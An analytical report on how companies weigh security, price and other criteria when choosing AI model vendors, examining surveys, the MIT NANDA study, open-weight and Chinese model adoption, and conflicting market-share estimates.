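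Many of the leaders' other measures are rules for their own companies. In September 2026, KPMG found that 49% had identified high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions on its own. Such a rule reflects concern about control, but companies can apply it to any vendor's model, as they can the spending limits in VentureBeat's surveys.

### Analyst firms

Analyst firms sell research to both buyers and vendors of technology. Futurum's *What's Driving IT Buying Decisions in 2026* reports that the share of CIOs naming cybersecurity tools as a reason for spending fell from 58.6% to 37.7% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. According to Futurum's *CIO AI Priorities Pivot From Productivity to Innovation* (2026), each quarterly survey had 203 to 248 respondents, so the fall is about twice its margin of error.

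In KPMG's surveys, the share of respondents citing cybersecurity as a barrier rose from 68% to 80% over roughly the same period. Both trends could be real, since a company that bought security tools in the spring may still worry about attacks in the autumn without needing more tools. Neither trend shows whether security became more important in choosing an AI model.

Futurum also asked buyers of business software what would persuade them to spend more. About 55% said proof that a product would integrate with their systems, the same share said evidence of faster results, and 54% said a clear total cost. This question comes closer to measuring what buyers would pay for than a list of worries does, but the published figures don't show how much more they would spend or whether proof of security was an option. Futurum, which sells independent research to vendors, concludes that vendors need such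 research to win over customers.

The analyst firm Gartner surveyed 2,501 CIOs and technology executives in May and June 2025. Chris Howard, its chief of research, said many of them now treated a vendor's location and data sovereignty (which country's laws apply to the data) as "a critical consideration" in choosing vendors. Gartner links this to geopolitics, so buyers could reject a vendor on these grounds however well its product protects data.

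Most respondents to such surveys are not about to change vendors. *IT Budgeting, AI Pricing Preferences, and Expectations* (Snoddy, 2025) reported that nearly 20% of respondents to a CIO poll by the research firm IDC expected changes in categories that included AI model providers and consultants. When asked about choosing a provider, many of the others are describing a past or hypothetical decision.

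### Whether sponsors get the answers they want

These sponsors have a commercial interest in security coming first. Google sells security products, and KPMG and EY advise companies on cyber risk. EY's *How telcos can transform their B2B growth outlook* uses the firm's ranking to advise telecom operators to "double down on your security credentials", and operators that take this advice may well hire consultants to help.

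But these firms have also published results that suit them less. KPMG and EY were both selling security advice when KPMG reported that performance came first and EY reported that speed did. The firms therefore probably don't simply produce the answers they want. There is stronger evidence that their commercial interests affect how they present the results. Google, for example, presented a reason for choosing a provider as an obstacle that its products could remove.

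Security also ranks high in surveys by organisations with less at stake. SurveyMonkey, which sells survey software, found in its undated *IT decision-makers* survey that security and reliability were the leading reasons for choosing an IT vendor, though the survey was not about AI. Security came second in Morning Consult's survey, which was about AI, and first or second in three of VentureBeat's agent surveys. Sponsors' interests therefore can't explain why security ranks high, though they may help explain why it so often ranks first.

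A survey with a neutral sponsor can still be biased by respondents' wish to look good. SurveyMonkey's respondents said familiarity and existing relationships were among the least important factors. That is hard to believe because most executives in Andreessen Horowitz's 2026 survey preferred established suppliers.

### Cost pressure in 2026

Cost seemed to become less of a concern during 2025. The consulting firm BCG found that IT buyers had focused less on cost since April 2025, while security and risk had become higher priorities. In KPMG's September survey, 14% of respondents cited budget limits as an obstacle to using agents, making it one of the least common obstacles, but that share rose to 26% in the survey KPMG published in January 2026.

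The evidence from 2026 is stronger because some of it concerns what companies did. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) reports that nearly half of the business leaders in KPMG's second-quarter global survey had scaled back AI agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. About a third struggled to understand how AI costs were structured. Among large US companies, the share that required a cost review before approving an AI project rose from 61% to 74% between KPMG's June and September surveys. The share with limits on tokens or computing power rose from 36% to 43%, though that rise could be due to chance.

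Google has changed its emphasis too. Parker (2026), a Google Cloud executive, introduced the 2026 edition of its survey by pointing to growing interest in "token efficiency". His evidence is a comparison of search terms, which is a better measure of which terms are popular than of what companies buy. Google also says that a company's choice of platform is key to its total costs, so it stands to benefit from buyers' worries about cost as well as their worries about security.

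KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for June found that 92% of 204 leaders said security, privacy and risk concerns would influence their AI strategy over the next six months, while 68% said the same of access to cheaper models. But 68% also named the balance between expanding AI and limiting carbon emissions, which probably affects these companies' choice of model less than price does. The question is so broad that leaders can agree that almost everything matters, so the 24-point gap between security and price is a poor measure of their relative importance.

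Greater cost pressure doesn't necessarily make price more important in choosing a vendor. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on tokens and has to cut that to $60,000. It could switch to a model that costs 40% less, or it could keep its current vendor and either shorten its prompts or shut down the agents that save the least money. Only the first option takes business away from the vendor because of its price. Many companies lack the information to choose well among these options, since only 26% of the leaders in KPMG's June survey said the operating costs of their AI systems were fully visible.

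## The MIT NANDA study and purchases made outside procurement

Interviews let buyers explain a choice in their own words instead of picking from a sponsor's list. The best-known interview study of how companies buy AI appeared in August 2025, but it became famous for claiming that 95% of companies' generative AI projects fail. The claim drove many technology companies' shares sharply lower, according to Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

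*The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) comes from Project NANDA, an offshoot of the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. Between January and June 2025, the team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. The *Fortune* article that made the study famous, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

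### What executives said about choosing vendors

The team sorted executives' answers into themes and counted how often each theme came up in purchasing decisions. This was the order:

| Place | What executives wanted | How one executive explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vendor they trust | Would rather wait for an existing partner to add AI than gamble on a start-up |
| 2 | Deep understanding of their workflow | Most vendors don't understand the company's approvals or data flows |
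| 3 | Minimal disruption to current tools | Nobody will use a product that doesn't connect to the company's systems |
| 4 | Clear data boundaries | Can't risk client data mixing with someone else's model |
| 5 | Ability to improve over time | After a week, the tool just repeats the same mistakes |
| 6 | Flexibility when things change | The company's process changes every quarter |

The explanation for "trust" is mostly about familiarity, which may also explain some of the preference for established suppliers in Andreessen Horowitz's 2026 survey. Buyers can also rely on familiarity when they can't get the information they need. In a buyer survey reported by CFOtech US, 78% said many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare, and 37% said that larger or more established suppliers are favoured when this happens.

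Price, model quality and the ability to limit or stop a system are all missing from the list. The wording of the interview script may partly explain this. Its question about the most important selection criteria included "trust, integration, data control" as examples, which closely match the themes in first, third and fourth place. Executives might have mentioned price more often if the interviewer had suggested it. Understanding of the workflow came second without being suggested, so it is probably the best-supported result in the ranking.

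Most teams were willing to help train an AI system if the benefits were clear and guardrails were in place. Guardrails did not come up in any other context.

### Where the 95% comes from

Challapally and colleagues write that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" from generative AI. The closest they come to supporting this with data is a chart of how far organisations got with two kinds of AI.

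| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reads the 5% as a share of all the organisations. On that reading, 20% of organisations had piloted a task-specific tool, and a quarter of those succeeded. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, argues that the chart is too poorly explained to show which group the 5% refers to. Wiblin's reading is very likely right, though, because Challapally and colleagues put the success rate for general-purpose pilots at about 83%. That is close to the 80% you get by dividing the share of all organisations that succeeded with those tools (40%) by the share that piloted them (50%).

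A project that "failed" could still have earned money. The team counted a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives credited it with a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Raynovich quotes Wharton business school professor Kevin Werbach, who notes that falling short of this standard is not the same as having no return. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are Completely Wrong*, adds that the team observed projects for only six months. The team itself reported that large companies took nine months or longer to move from a pilot to full implementation.

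The sample is also small. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin believes, it represents two or three organisations. Even if the organisations had been a random sample, with three successes out of 52 the true share could be from about 1% to 16%.

Another widely repeated finding is that bought tools succeed more often than those built in-house. Estrada wrote that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often", but the report's success rates are about 67% for bought tools and 33% for internal builds, which makes internal builds half as successful. Both rates are above 25%, so the team must have counted different projects or used a looser definition of success.

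### Which criticisms affect the vendor ranking

The main objections to the 95% figure don't apply to the ranking of vendor criteria. An executive can describe how the company picks vendors whether or not its last pilot succeeded, and the ranking doesn't depend on how long the researchers followed a project.

The criticisms of the sample do apply. Sanders objects that the report gives no details of the interviewees' seniority, technical knowledge or company size. Only one of the two interview scripts, the one for executives, asked about selecting vendors, so fewer than 52 people may have answered that question. Even with 52, the margin of error for a percentage near 50% would be 14 points, enough for neighbouring themes to swap places by chance. The ranking also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. A remark about trusting a vendor with client data could fit under "trust" or "data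 boundaries", and the researchers describe no check that a second person would have made the same choice.

The authors' interests are another problem. According to Wiblin, all four develop or sell software for AI agents, and they conclude that companies need agents that remember and learn. But "ability to improve over time" came only fifth in their own ranking, which doesn't help their argument and so suggests they didn't shape the ranking to fit it. The ranking is still best treated as a rough guide to what some executives talked about in early 2025.

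### Madrona's survey of pilots and purchases

*Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, 2026) is a newer survey that covers some of the same decisions at larger companies. Its 150 respondents, surveyed in May 2026, worked at director level or above at North American and European companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami work for Madrona, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and wrote the report as advice for founders.

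Security, privacy and compliance was the top purchase criterion in Madrona's survey, and integration was second. "Clear data boundaries" came fourth in the NANDA interviews, but Madrona's category is much broader, and respondents may be more likely to choose security from a list than to bring it up themselves.

Madrona also asked why pilots had not led to full contracts, and respondents could give up to three reasons. They cited integration problems (55%) and security, privacy or compliance requirements (52%) about equally often. But 31% ranked security first, compared with 16% for integration, a gap larger than chance would normally produce. Only 30% cited price, and 27% said the product had not worked as promised.

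When Madrona asked what had tipped the decision to expand a pilot, the answers were quite different. Strong user adoption came first at 65%, followed by executive support (61%), integration (59%) and a clear return on investment (49%). Favourable pricing or contract terms got 16%. Security is not among the published factors. Either Madrona left it off the list or at most 13% of respondents chose it, since each could choose no more than three factors and the published ones add up to 287%.

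This pattern fits the idea that security is an entry requirement. It is better evidence than most of the surveys provide because the same 150 people answered both questions. Fu and colleagues write that security matters more than product features in the final decision, but the factors they published don't show this.

### Employees who choose for themselves

Surveys of executives miss some of the people who choose AI. In Madrona's survey, a department head or an individual team made the decision at about six in ten companies, even though central IT often held the budget. Only 2% of respondents said that teams managed AI spending ad hoc, but a director can't report a subscription that an employee pays for with a personal card.

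Challapally and colleagues call such unofficial use the "shadow AI economy". They write that workers from over 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Their chart instead gives 90% as the share of *employees* who use language models regularly. These measures can differ widely, since if 50 companies had 100 employees each and one person at each company used ChatGPT, 100% of companies would have a user but only 1% of employees would use it.

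The version about companies is more plausible, and it is the one Fortune (2025) reported. Elsewhere in the study, the share of knowledge workers who use AI tools personally is just over 40%. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that unofficial use was widespread, but it shows little about how much of a company's work that use covered.

The 40% figure is probably out of date too, at least for large companies. In Madrona's 2026 survey, 63% of companies were paying customers of OpenAI and 60% of Anthropic.

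Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications in 2025 came through products that individual users adopt first, compared with 7% for traditional software. That would be about $5 billion of the $19 billion that companies spent on AI applications. They added that the share could be close to 40% if it included tools such as ChatGPT Plus that employees pay for themselves. Reaching 40% would take roughly $4 billion of such purchases, if Menlo also counted them in the total.

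Neither percentage measures spending that companies never approved. Tully and colleagues classified vendors by how they sell, so the 27% probably includes contracts that procurement staff signed after employees had picked the product. The automation company n8n, for example, often signed a contract only after hundreds of a customer's employees were already using its software. The 40% is even rougher because it relies on an estimate that about 27% of ChatGPT use is for work (the match with the other 27% is a coincidence), which measures use rather than spending. Menlo has invested in companies that sell this way, including the dictation app Wispr Flow, so it benefits if investors and founders believe the approach works.

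### What employees weigh

The NANDA team asked users why they preferred general-purpose chatbots to their company's specialised tools. The most common reason was better answers, followed by familiarity with the interface and greater trust in the tool. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she found the firm's tool rigid. With ChatGPT, she could "guide the conversation and iterate" until she had what she needed.

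That is a preference for controllability, meaning the ability to correct a system's work. A security department usually cares more about limiting what the system can access. The lawyer's choice gave her more control over the draft, but if she used a personal account, her firm had less control over where its contracts went.

She did not rely on ChatGPT for high-stakes contracts because, she said, it forgot clients' preferences and repeated mistakes. She didn't mention confidentiality. But users' silence on data protection is weak evidence of indifference, because the study's interview script had no question about it. The questions covered usability, fit with users' work and trust in the tool's outputs.

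A chatbot subscription cost about $20 a month, so price probably matters less to these users than to a company buying thousands of licences. Many respondents to the first practitioner survey by State of AI, a yearly report on the field, paid for AI themselves. They were unusually engaged users, so the result shows that some people will pay for a tool they like, but not how common this is among employees.

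### Whether security requirements bind these choices

Employees who use personal AI accounts for work are still bound by their company's data rules, but the protections the company negotiated with a vendor may not apply. Suppose a bank's contract bars its AI provider from training on the bank's data. If an analyst pastes a client's financial records into a personal account with the same provider, consumer terms apply instead of the bank's contract. The bank also can't audit the conversation if it doesn't know about it.

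Banning personal tools doesn't solve this, according to MIT CISR (2024), a research centre at MIT's business school. It warned that employees' own AI tools raise the risk of data loss and security breaches, and recommended giving staff approved tools to make personal ones less appealing. The quality of the approved tool therefore affects security. If it is much worse than the one employees can get for $20, some will use their own, and the company may end up less secure than if it had approved a better model with slightly weaker terms.

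Security requirements probably constrain the use of agents more than the use of chatbots. An employee can copy text into a chatbot without anyone's help, but an agent that updates customer records needs access to the company's database, which the IT department can refuse. The company can therefore demand logs and spending limits before granting access. It has less control when employees can pass on access they already have, for instance by letting an agent work in a browser where they are logged in.

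Employees and companies may also want different amounts of restraint from an AI agent. An agent that asks for approval before every deletion slows the employee down, while the company bears most of the loss if the agent deletes the wrong records. An employee choosing alone would so tend to accept less restraint than the company, although an employee who might be blamed for the loss also has a reason to be careful. No employee in these studies was asked to choose between a faster agent and one that is easier to stop.

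## Open-weight and Chinese models as a test of security against price

Price and security can conflict when a company chooses between closed and open-weight models. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's cloud partners, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen).

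Open-weight and Chinese models are cheap and often nearly as capable as the leaders. *Small Is Beautiful* (2026), a blog post, describes a Bloomberg test in which seven models built a website for a fictional coffee shop. The two best were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99, and Kimi K3, which cost $11.99. A company that turns down a model like Kimi must have a reason other than price. The reason may be security, but it could also be weaker performance on the company's own tasks, the work of running the model, or fear of a future ban.

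### Why security can count for or against an open model

Much of the security risk depends on who runs the model.

| Who runs the model | Who receives the company's data |
|---|---|
| A Chinese developer, as an online service | The developer, which is subject to Chinese law |
| A US developer of a closed model, as an online service | The developer, under its contract with the customer |
| A US cloud company that hosts an open-weight model | The cloud company, but not the model's developer |
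| The buyer, on its own machines | Nobody outside the company |

A bank with strict data rules could therefore reject DeepSeek's own service but prefer a downloaded DeepSeek model to any closed one. Kulp (2026) writes in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open-weight models are far from the norm in companies but more popular in highly regulated industries. One software executive told Kulp that these models also remove the risk of an AI developer launching a competing product.

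Controlling where the data is stored doesn't remove every risk. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warns that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests may miss. The committees' chairmen have a political stake in this warning, since they want the United States to build its own alternatives. But if a model from any country writes subtly insecure code, it will do so on any server.

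Open weights also give the buyer more control. The company can keep the same version for years, train it further or switch it off, and no supplier can withdraw it. But according to 观察者网, Menlo Ventures found that only 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those that did relied on outside partners. A company can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a preference for open weights doesn't show that a buyer wants restrained AI.

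### What buyers reported in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues reported that 23% of enterprises in Andreessen Horowitz's June 2025 survey had OpenAI's o3 in production and 3% had DeepSeek. With 100 respondents, that gap is about twice its margin of error. The gap is a poor measure of how much security matters, though, because OpenAI already led the market. A company with an OpenAI contract could add o3 without approving a new supplier, while DeepSeek required a new supplier or a new host.

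Larger companies in that survey used open models such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral more than smaller ones did. The larger companies typically wanted to run models on their own premises for data security and compliance, or to train them for specific tasks. Security concerns led some of them to choose open models, and may have led others to avoid DeepSeek, a Chinese model. DeepSeek was more popular at start-ups, which often have no security department but also have less money.

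Menlo's estimate of open models' share of enterprise use fell from 19% to 11% in the year to December 2025. Tully and colleagues attributed part of the fall to Llama, the most widely adopted open model, which had not had a major release since April. Chinese open models made up about 1% of all use. Tully and colleagues called companies "particularly cautious" towards these models, but published no answers from buyers about why.

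A month later, Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz reported that over a third of enterprises preferred closed models. They gave three reasons: how quickly model quality was changing, a shortage of AI staff and, to their surprise, data security. The last two are probably related, since a company without skilled engineers may protect its own server less well than a model developer protects its service. Respondents also said that the total costs of open and closed models were converging, and that where closed models still cost more, their greater capability justified the price.

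In November 2026, Menlo Ventures put open models at 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, down from 6% a year earlier, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Price accounts for nearly all of the difference between 19% and 4%. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70. For every 100 million tokens, companies would pay $2.47 for the 19 million from open models and $56.70 for the other 81 million, which makes the open share 4.2%. The drop from 6% doesn't show that buyers were losing interest, because token use of open models grew 22.5-fold in a year. Their price fell by a factor of 3.3 over the same period, so spending on them rose almost sevenfold.

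Chinese models received 89% of spending on open models, including 61% for Kimi alone, while Llama received 7%. If Chinese models cost about the same per token as other open models, they accounted for about 17% of US companies' usage, up from 1% a year earlier. The true figure may be lower, because Kimi may cost more than the average open model, but these numbers are hard to explain without a large rise.

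That rise is useful evidence about the low figures of 2025. The developers were still Chinese and subject to Chinese law, so most of the new users can't have been rejecting the models for their origin alone. But the models had also improved, prices had fallen and American companies were hosting them. Better models and lower prices would attract buyers who had never worried much about security, and American hosting would attract those whose security requirements had previously ruled the models out.

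### Which explanations the surveys can separate

The most detailed evidence on obstacles to open models comes from a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications. The research company SlashData ran it with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source AI. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 51% of developers using open models had them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

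Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) lists the difficulties they named:

| Difficulty with open models | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Model performance | 17% |

This survey covers performance separately from the work of running a model, and performance looks like the smaller problem. Executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey put more emphasis on quality. The results may differ because developers had already chosen tasks that open models could handle. Closed models still had clear advantages in some work. In one test that required finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

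The survey separates security from deployment less well, because it lists security as one option but splits the work of running a model across at least three. The table therefore understates how much operations matter overall. Mozilla also compared developers who had given up open models with those still using them. About the same share of each group named compliance, and the same was true of cost, but those who had left named operational problems more often. Security therefore doesn't seem to drive many developers away once they have started using open models, though it could still stop a company from starting, as an entry requirement would.

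Among professional developers, the share with closed models in production was 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises, while the share with open models was 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that a lack of money or expertise wouldn't stop large companies, so the problem must be immature tools. But large companies also tend to have stricter security and legal reviews. If those reviews blocked open models about as often as bigger engineering teams got them working, the use of open models would also differ little by company size.

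Answers also differ greatly by job. In a survey for McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, 56% of leaders named security and compliance as a leading barrier to open-source AI, about twice the share among developers in Mozilla's survey. The question formats differ, so the comparison is approximate. The gap resembles the one between IT managers and engineers in Menlo's two surveys on switching models.

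None of the published results separates security from legal or political caution. "Compliance" can mean protecting customers' data, obeying a licence or avoiding a company under US sanctions. The Chinese developer Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, and some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. A company might avoid Kimi because it fears a similar order to remove the model, even if its security staff had no objection to it.

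Mozilla's regional results give a rough idea of how much a model's national origin might matter. In Greater China, where Chinese models are domestic products, 18% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models, compared with 20% in Western Europe and Israel, 27% in North America and 39% in South Asia. The small gap between Greater China and Western Europe and Israel suggests that worry about Chinese models doesn't cause most of the concern. The North American figure leaves more room for such a worry. But developers were answering about all open models, including American ones. To measure the effect of origin, a surveyor would need to ask the same buyer about two similar models from different countries.

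### Adoption in late 2026

Recent adoption figures range from 4% to 56%, largely because they measure different things. Several come from gateways, which pass a company's requests to many models and record the traffic. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) gives figures for the gateway of Vercel, a web-development company. *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) covers the gateway of the data company Databricks, which more than 10,000 organisations use. *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (凤凰网, 2026) gives figures for OpenRouter, a service popular with developers and start-ups. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, which handles companies' payments.

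| What the figure counts | Latest share in 2026 | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | 56% (August) | 7% (December 2025) |
| Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | 55% (early November) | – |
| Open-weight share of tokens for models hosted by Databricks | 30.9% (early November) | 7.3% (July 2026) |
| Open-weight share of US companies' tokens (Menlo) | 19% (September) | 11% (September 2025) |
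| AI-buying businesses that pay for a platform serving open models (Ramp) | 6.1% (July) | 4.5% (January 2026) |
| Open-weight share of US companies' model spending (Menlo) | 4% (September) | 6% (September 2025) |

The high shares are all shares of tokens, so a few heavy users can raise them a lot. According to *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the median AI bill in June among the businesses on Ramp's list of platform customers was $248 per employee. That is roughly 23 times what the median AI-buying business paid. Ramp found no sign that these businesses were replacing OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's 6.1% figure is only a proxy, because it misses companies that download a model and run it themselves.

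The Databricks figure comes closest to a test of price with security held constant. Databricks hosts all the models in the count, so choosing an open one makes little difference to where a customer's data goes. The open share rose from 7.3% in July to about 33% in September, then settled at around 31% as OpenAI cut its prices. Le Monde Informatique cautions that this timing doesn't prove the price cuts caused the levelling off. Capability may also have contributed to the rise, since DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 passed 93.1% of Databricks' coding tasks, compared with 89.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Still, the only open-weight developers Databricks names in its usage charts are Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all Chinese, so many customers were evidently willing to use Chinese models once an American company hosted them.

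The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made the Chinese models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for all its engineers and moved routine work such as code review to them. 凤凰网 reports that Coinbase's AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing. Lindy, an AI start-up with 25 employees, replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 in June after its spending on models exceeded its payroll, and said the cost of running models fell by about 95%. Companies that save this much are more likely to make the news, so their savings cannot be taken as typical. In August, PwC's chief AI engineer told Kulp that clients were talking a lot about open-weight models but that he did not yet see them in use at scale.

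### Buyers who cannot say which models they run

In VentureBeat's September 2026 infrastructure survey, 27% of respondents could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, and most users of open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese lab. Even with random sampling, the margin of error on the 27% would be about 9 points. Still, the result complicates surveys in which buyers express concern about Chinese AI, because those buyers may not know whether they are using it.

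A buyer who cares only about where data goes needs to know who hosts a model, not who trained it. That buyer can enforce a policy of using only approved American hosts without asking where a model came from. A buyer worried about hidden flaws in a model, or about a future ban, does need to know its origin. Without a list of the models in use, that buyer can block an obvious purchase, such as a subscription to DeepSeek's own service, but can't do much else. It may also be that concern about a model's origin is weak, and that people mention it because it sounds responsible.

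Buyers sometimes can't easily tell whether a product uses a Chinese model. A supplier can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and put it inside a product without disclosing its origin. The coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one, so a customer that has never approved a Chinese developer may be using Chinese AI through Cursor. This also casts some doubt on the low 2025 figures from Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo, because both relied on respondents who may not have known about every model their companies used.

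Some companies do keep track of the Chinese models they use. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families whose computing and operating costs had reached at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so this use doesn't appear in those developers' sales. Both companies knowingly used Chinese models. The committees accept that hosting in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

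The commercial value of a buyer's concern to a developer depends on whether the buyer acts on it. An American company that releases an open-weight model can charge extra for its origin only to customers who check where models come from. Similarly, a customer who doesn't know which model a product uses can't favor that product for having a model that is easier to control.

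## Survey answers checked against purchase records and choice experiments

Nobody can directly check whether a buyer who says security comes first really chooses that way. But the same surveys cover which vendors companies use and how they divide their spending, and outsiders can compare those answers with one another and with payment data.

### Two surveys with different market leaders

In December 2025, Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on direct access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Seven weeks later, Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so each firm ranked a company it has invested in first. Both firms used survey data from late 2025, so timing probably explains little of the gap.

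The samples differ more. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at very large companies in several regions and left out AI coding start-ups. Menlo surveyed 495 US decision-makers and also counted start-ups' applications. Coding uses a lot of tokens, and Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%.

Even so, the samples probably can't explain the whole gap. If OpenAI had 56% of spending at very large companies, 21% at other companies and 27% overall, very large companies would have to make up only 17% of the market (0.17 × 56 + 0.83 × 21 ≈ 27).

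The two firms may also have measured different markets. Menlo's shares cover only models that companies call from their own software through an API. Menlo counts subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work as applications, and estimated that companies spent $7.2 billion on such assistants in 2025, compared with $12.5 billion on APIs. Wang and colleagues don't say in their text whether "wallet share" includes subscriptions. They found that OpenAI was strongest in uses such as general-purpose chatbots, so including subscriptions would probably raise its share. Differences in definition can change spending figures greatly. Published figures for AI spending in 2025 ranged from Menlo's $37 billion to Gartner's $1.478 trillion, and Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, considers each correct within its own scope.

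How a survey weights its answers can matter just as much. Suppose nine companies each spend $1 million, all with OpenAI, and a tenth spends $40 million with Anthropic and $10 million with OpenAI. Averaging the ten companies' percentages gives OpenAI 92% of the market, but adding up the dollars gives it 32%. Menlo asked what share of a company's AI work ran on each model, then weighted the answers by the size of each application. Andreessen Horowitz doesn't say whether it averaged companies' percentages or added up dollars.

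Developers' revenue offers a partial check. Anthropic's 40% share of a $12.5 billion market, as Menlo estimates it, comes to $5 billion. But Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue from all its customers in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion. Menlo may have overestimated either the market or Anthropic's share of it. Menlo and Peterson could also both be right, if the 40% describes the end of the year, when Anthropic was selling more, or if Anthropic's revenue leaves out part of what customers pay cloud companies for Claude.

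By spring 2026, Menlo's order looked more plausible. Peterson cites OpenAI's report of about $2 billion in monthly revenue in March and Anthropic's report in May of an annual rate above $47 billion, nearly twice OpenAI's annualized figure. These totals include sales to consumers, and the two companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. Menlo Ventures estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had 55% of companies' API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The CIOs in Andreessen Horowitz's survey had expected OpenAI to have 53% that year and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Their forecast could still be closer to the truth for very large companies.

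Each firm could have reached a result that suits it by honestly studying the part of the market it knows best. The same decisions about whom to survey and what to count affect findings on buyers' criteria, as with the IT managers and engineers in Menlo's two surveys on switching models. The 29-point gap in OpenAI's share is larger than the 24-point fall in security between those surveys. A bad estimate of market share will eventually conflict with published revenue, but companies publish nothing that could contradict a bad estimate of why they switched.

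### What Ramp, OpenRouter and YipitData record

Payment and usage data avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to remember or estimate what a company bought. The payments company Ramp publishes a monthly index of AI purchases. The Ramp figures below come from Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The OpenRouter figures come from Menlo Ventures, and those for the research company YipitData come from Wang and colleagues.

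| Source | What it records | Figures | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Whether a US business paid an AI vendor during the month, by card or invoice | October 2026: Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI (maker of Grok) 6.3%, any AI vendor 56.8% | Many large companies, which manage expenses through other suppliers |
| OpenRouter | Tokens and dollars for requests sent through its marketplace | Autumn 2026: agents account for 80% of tokens, about 131 trillion a week | Companies that buy directly from a developer or cloud provider |
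| YipitData | Which vendors about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies use | January 2026: OpenAI about 85%, Anthropic about 55% | Small businesses |

YipitData's figures suggest that executives answer factual questions fairly accurately. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 78% of companies had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's. Both shares are somewhat lower than YipitData's, which would make sense if YipitData's panel also counts companies that are only testing a model.

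Ramp's percentages measure how many businesses pay each vendor, not market share, so a company that adds a second vendor raises that vendor's figure without lowering the first one's. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid at least one AI vendor, while the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those buying AI. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the overlap was 16% in early 2026, up from 8% a year before.

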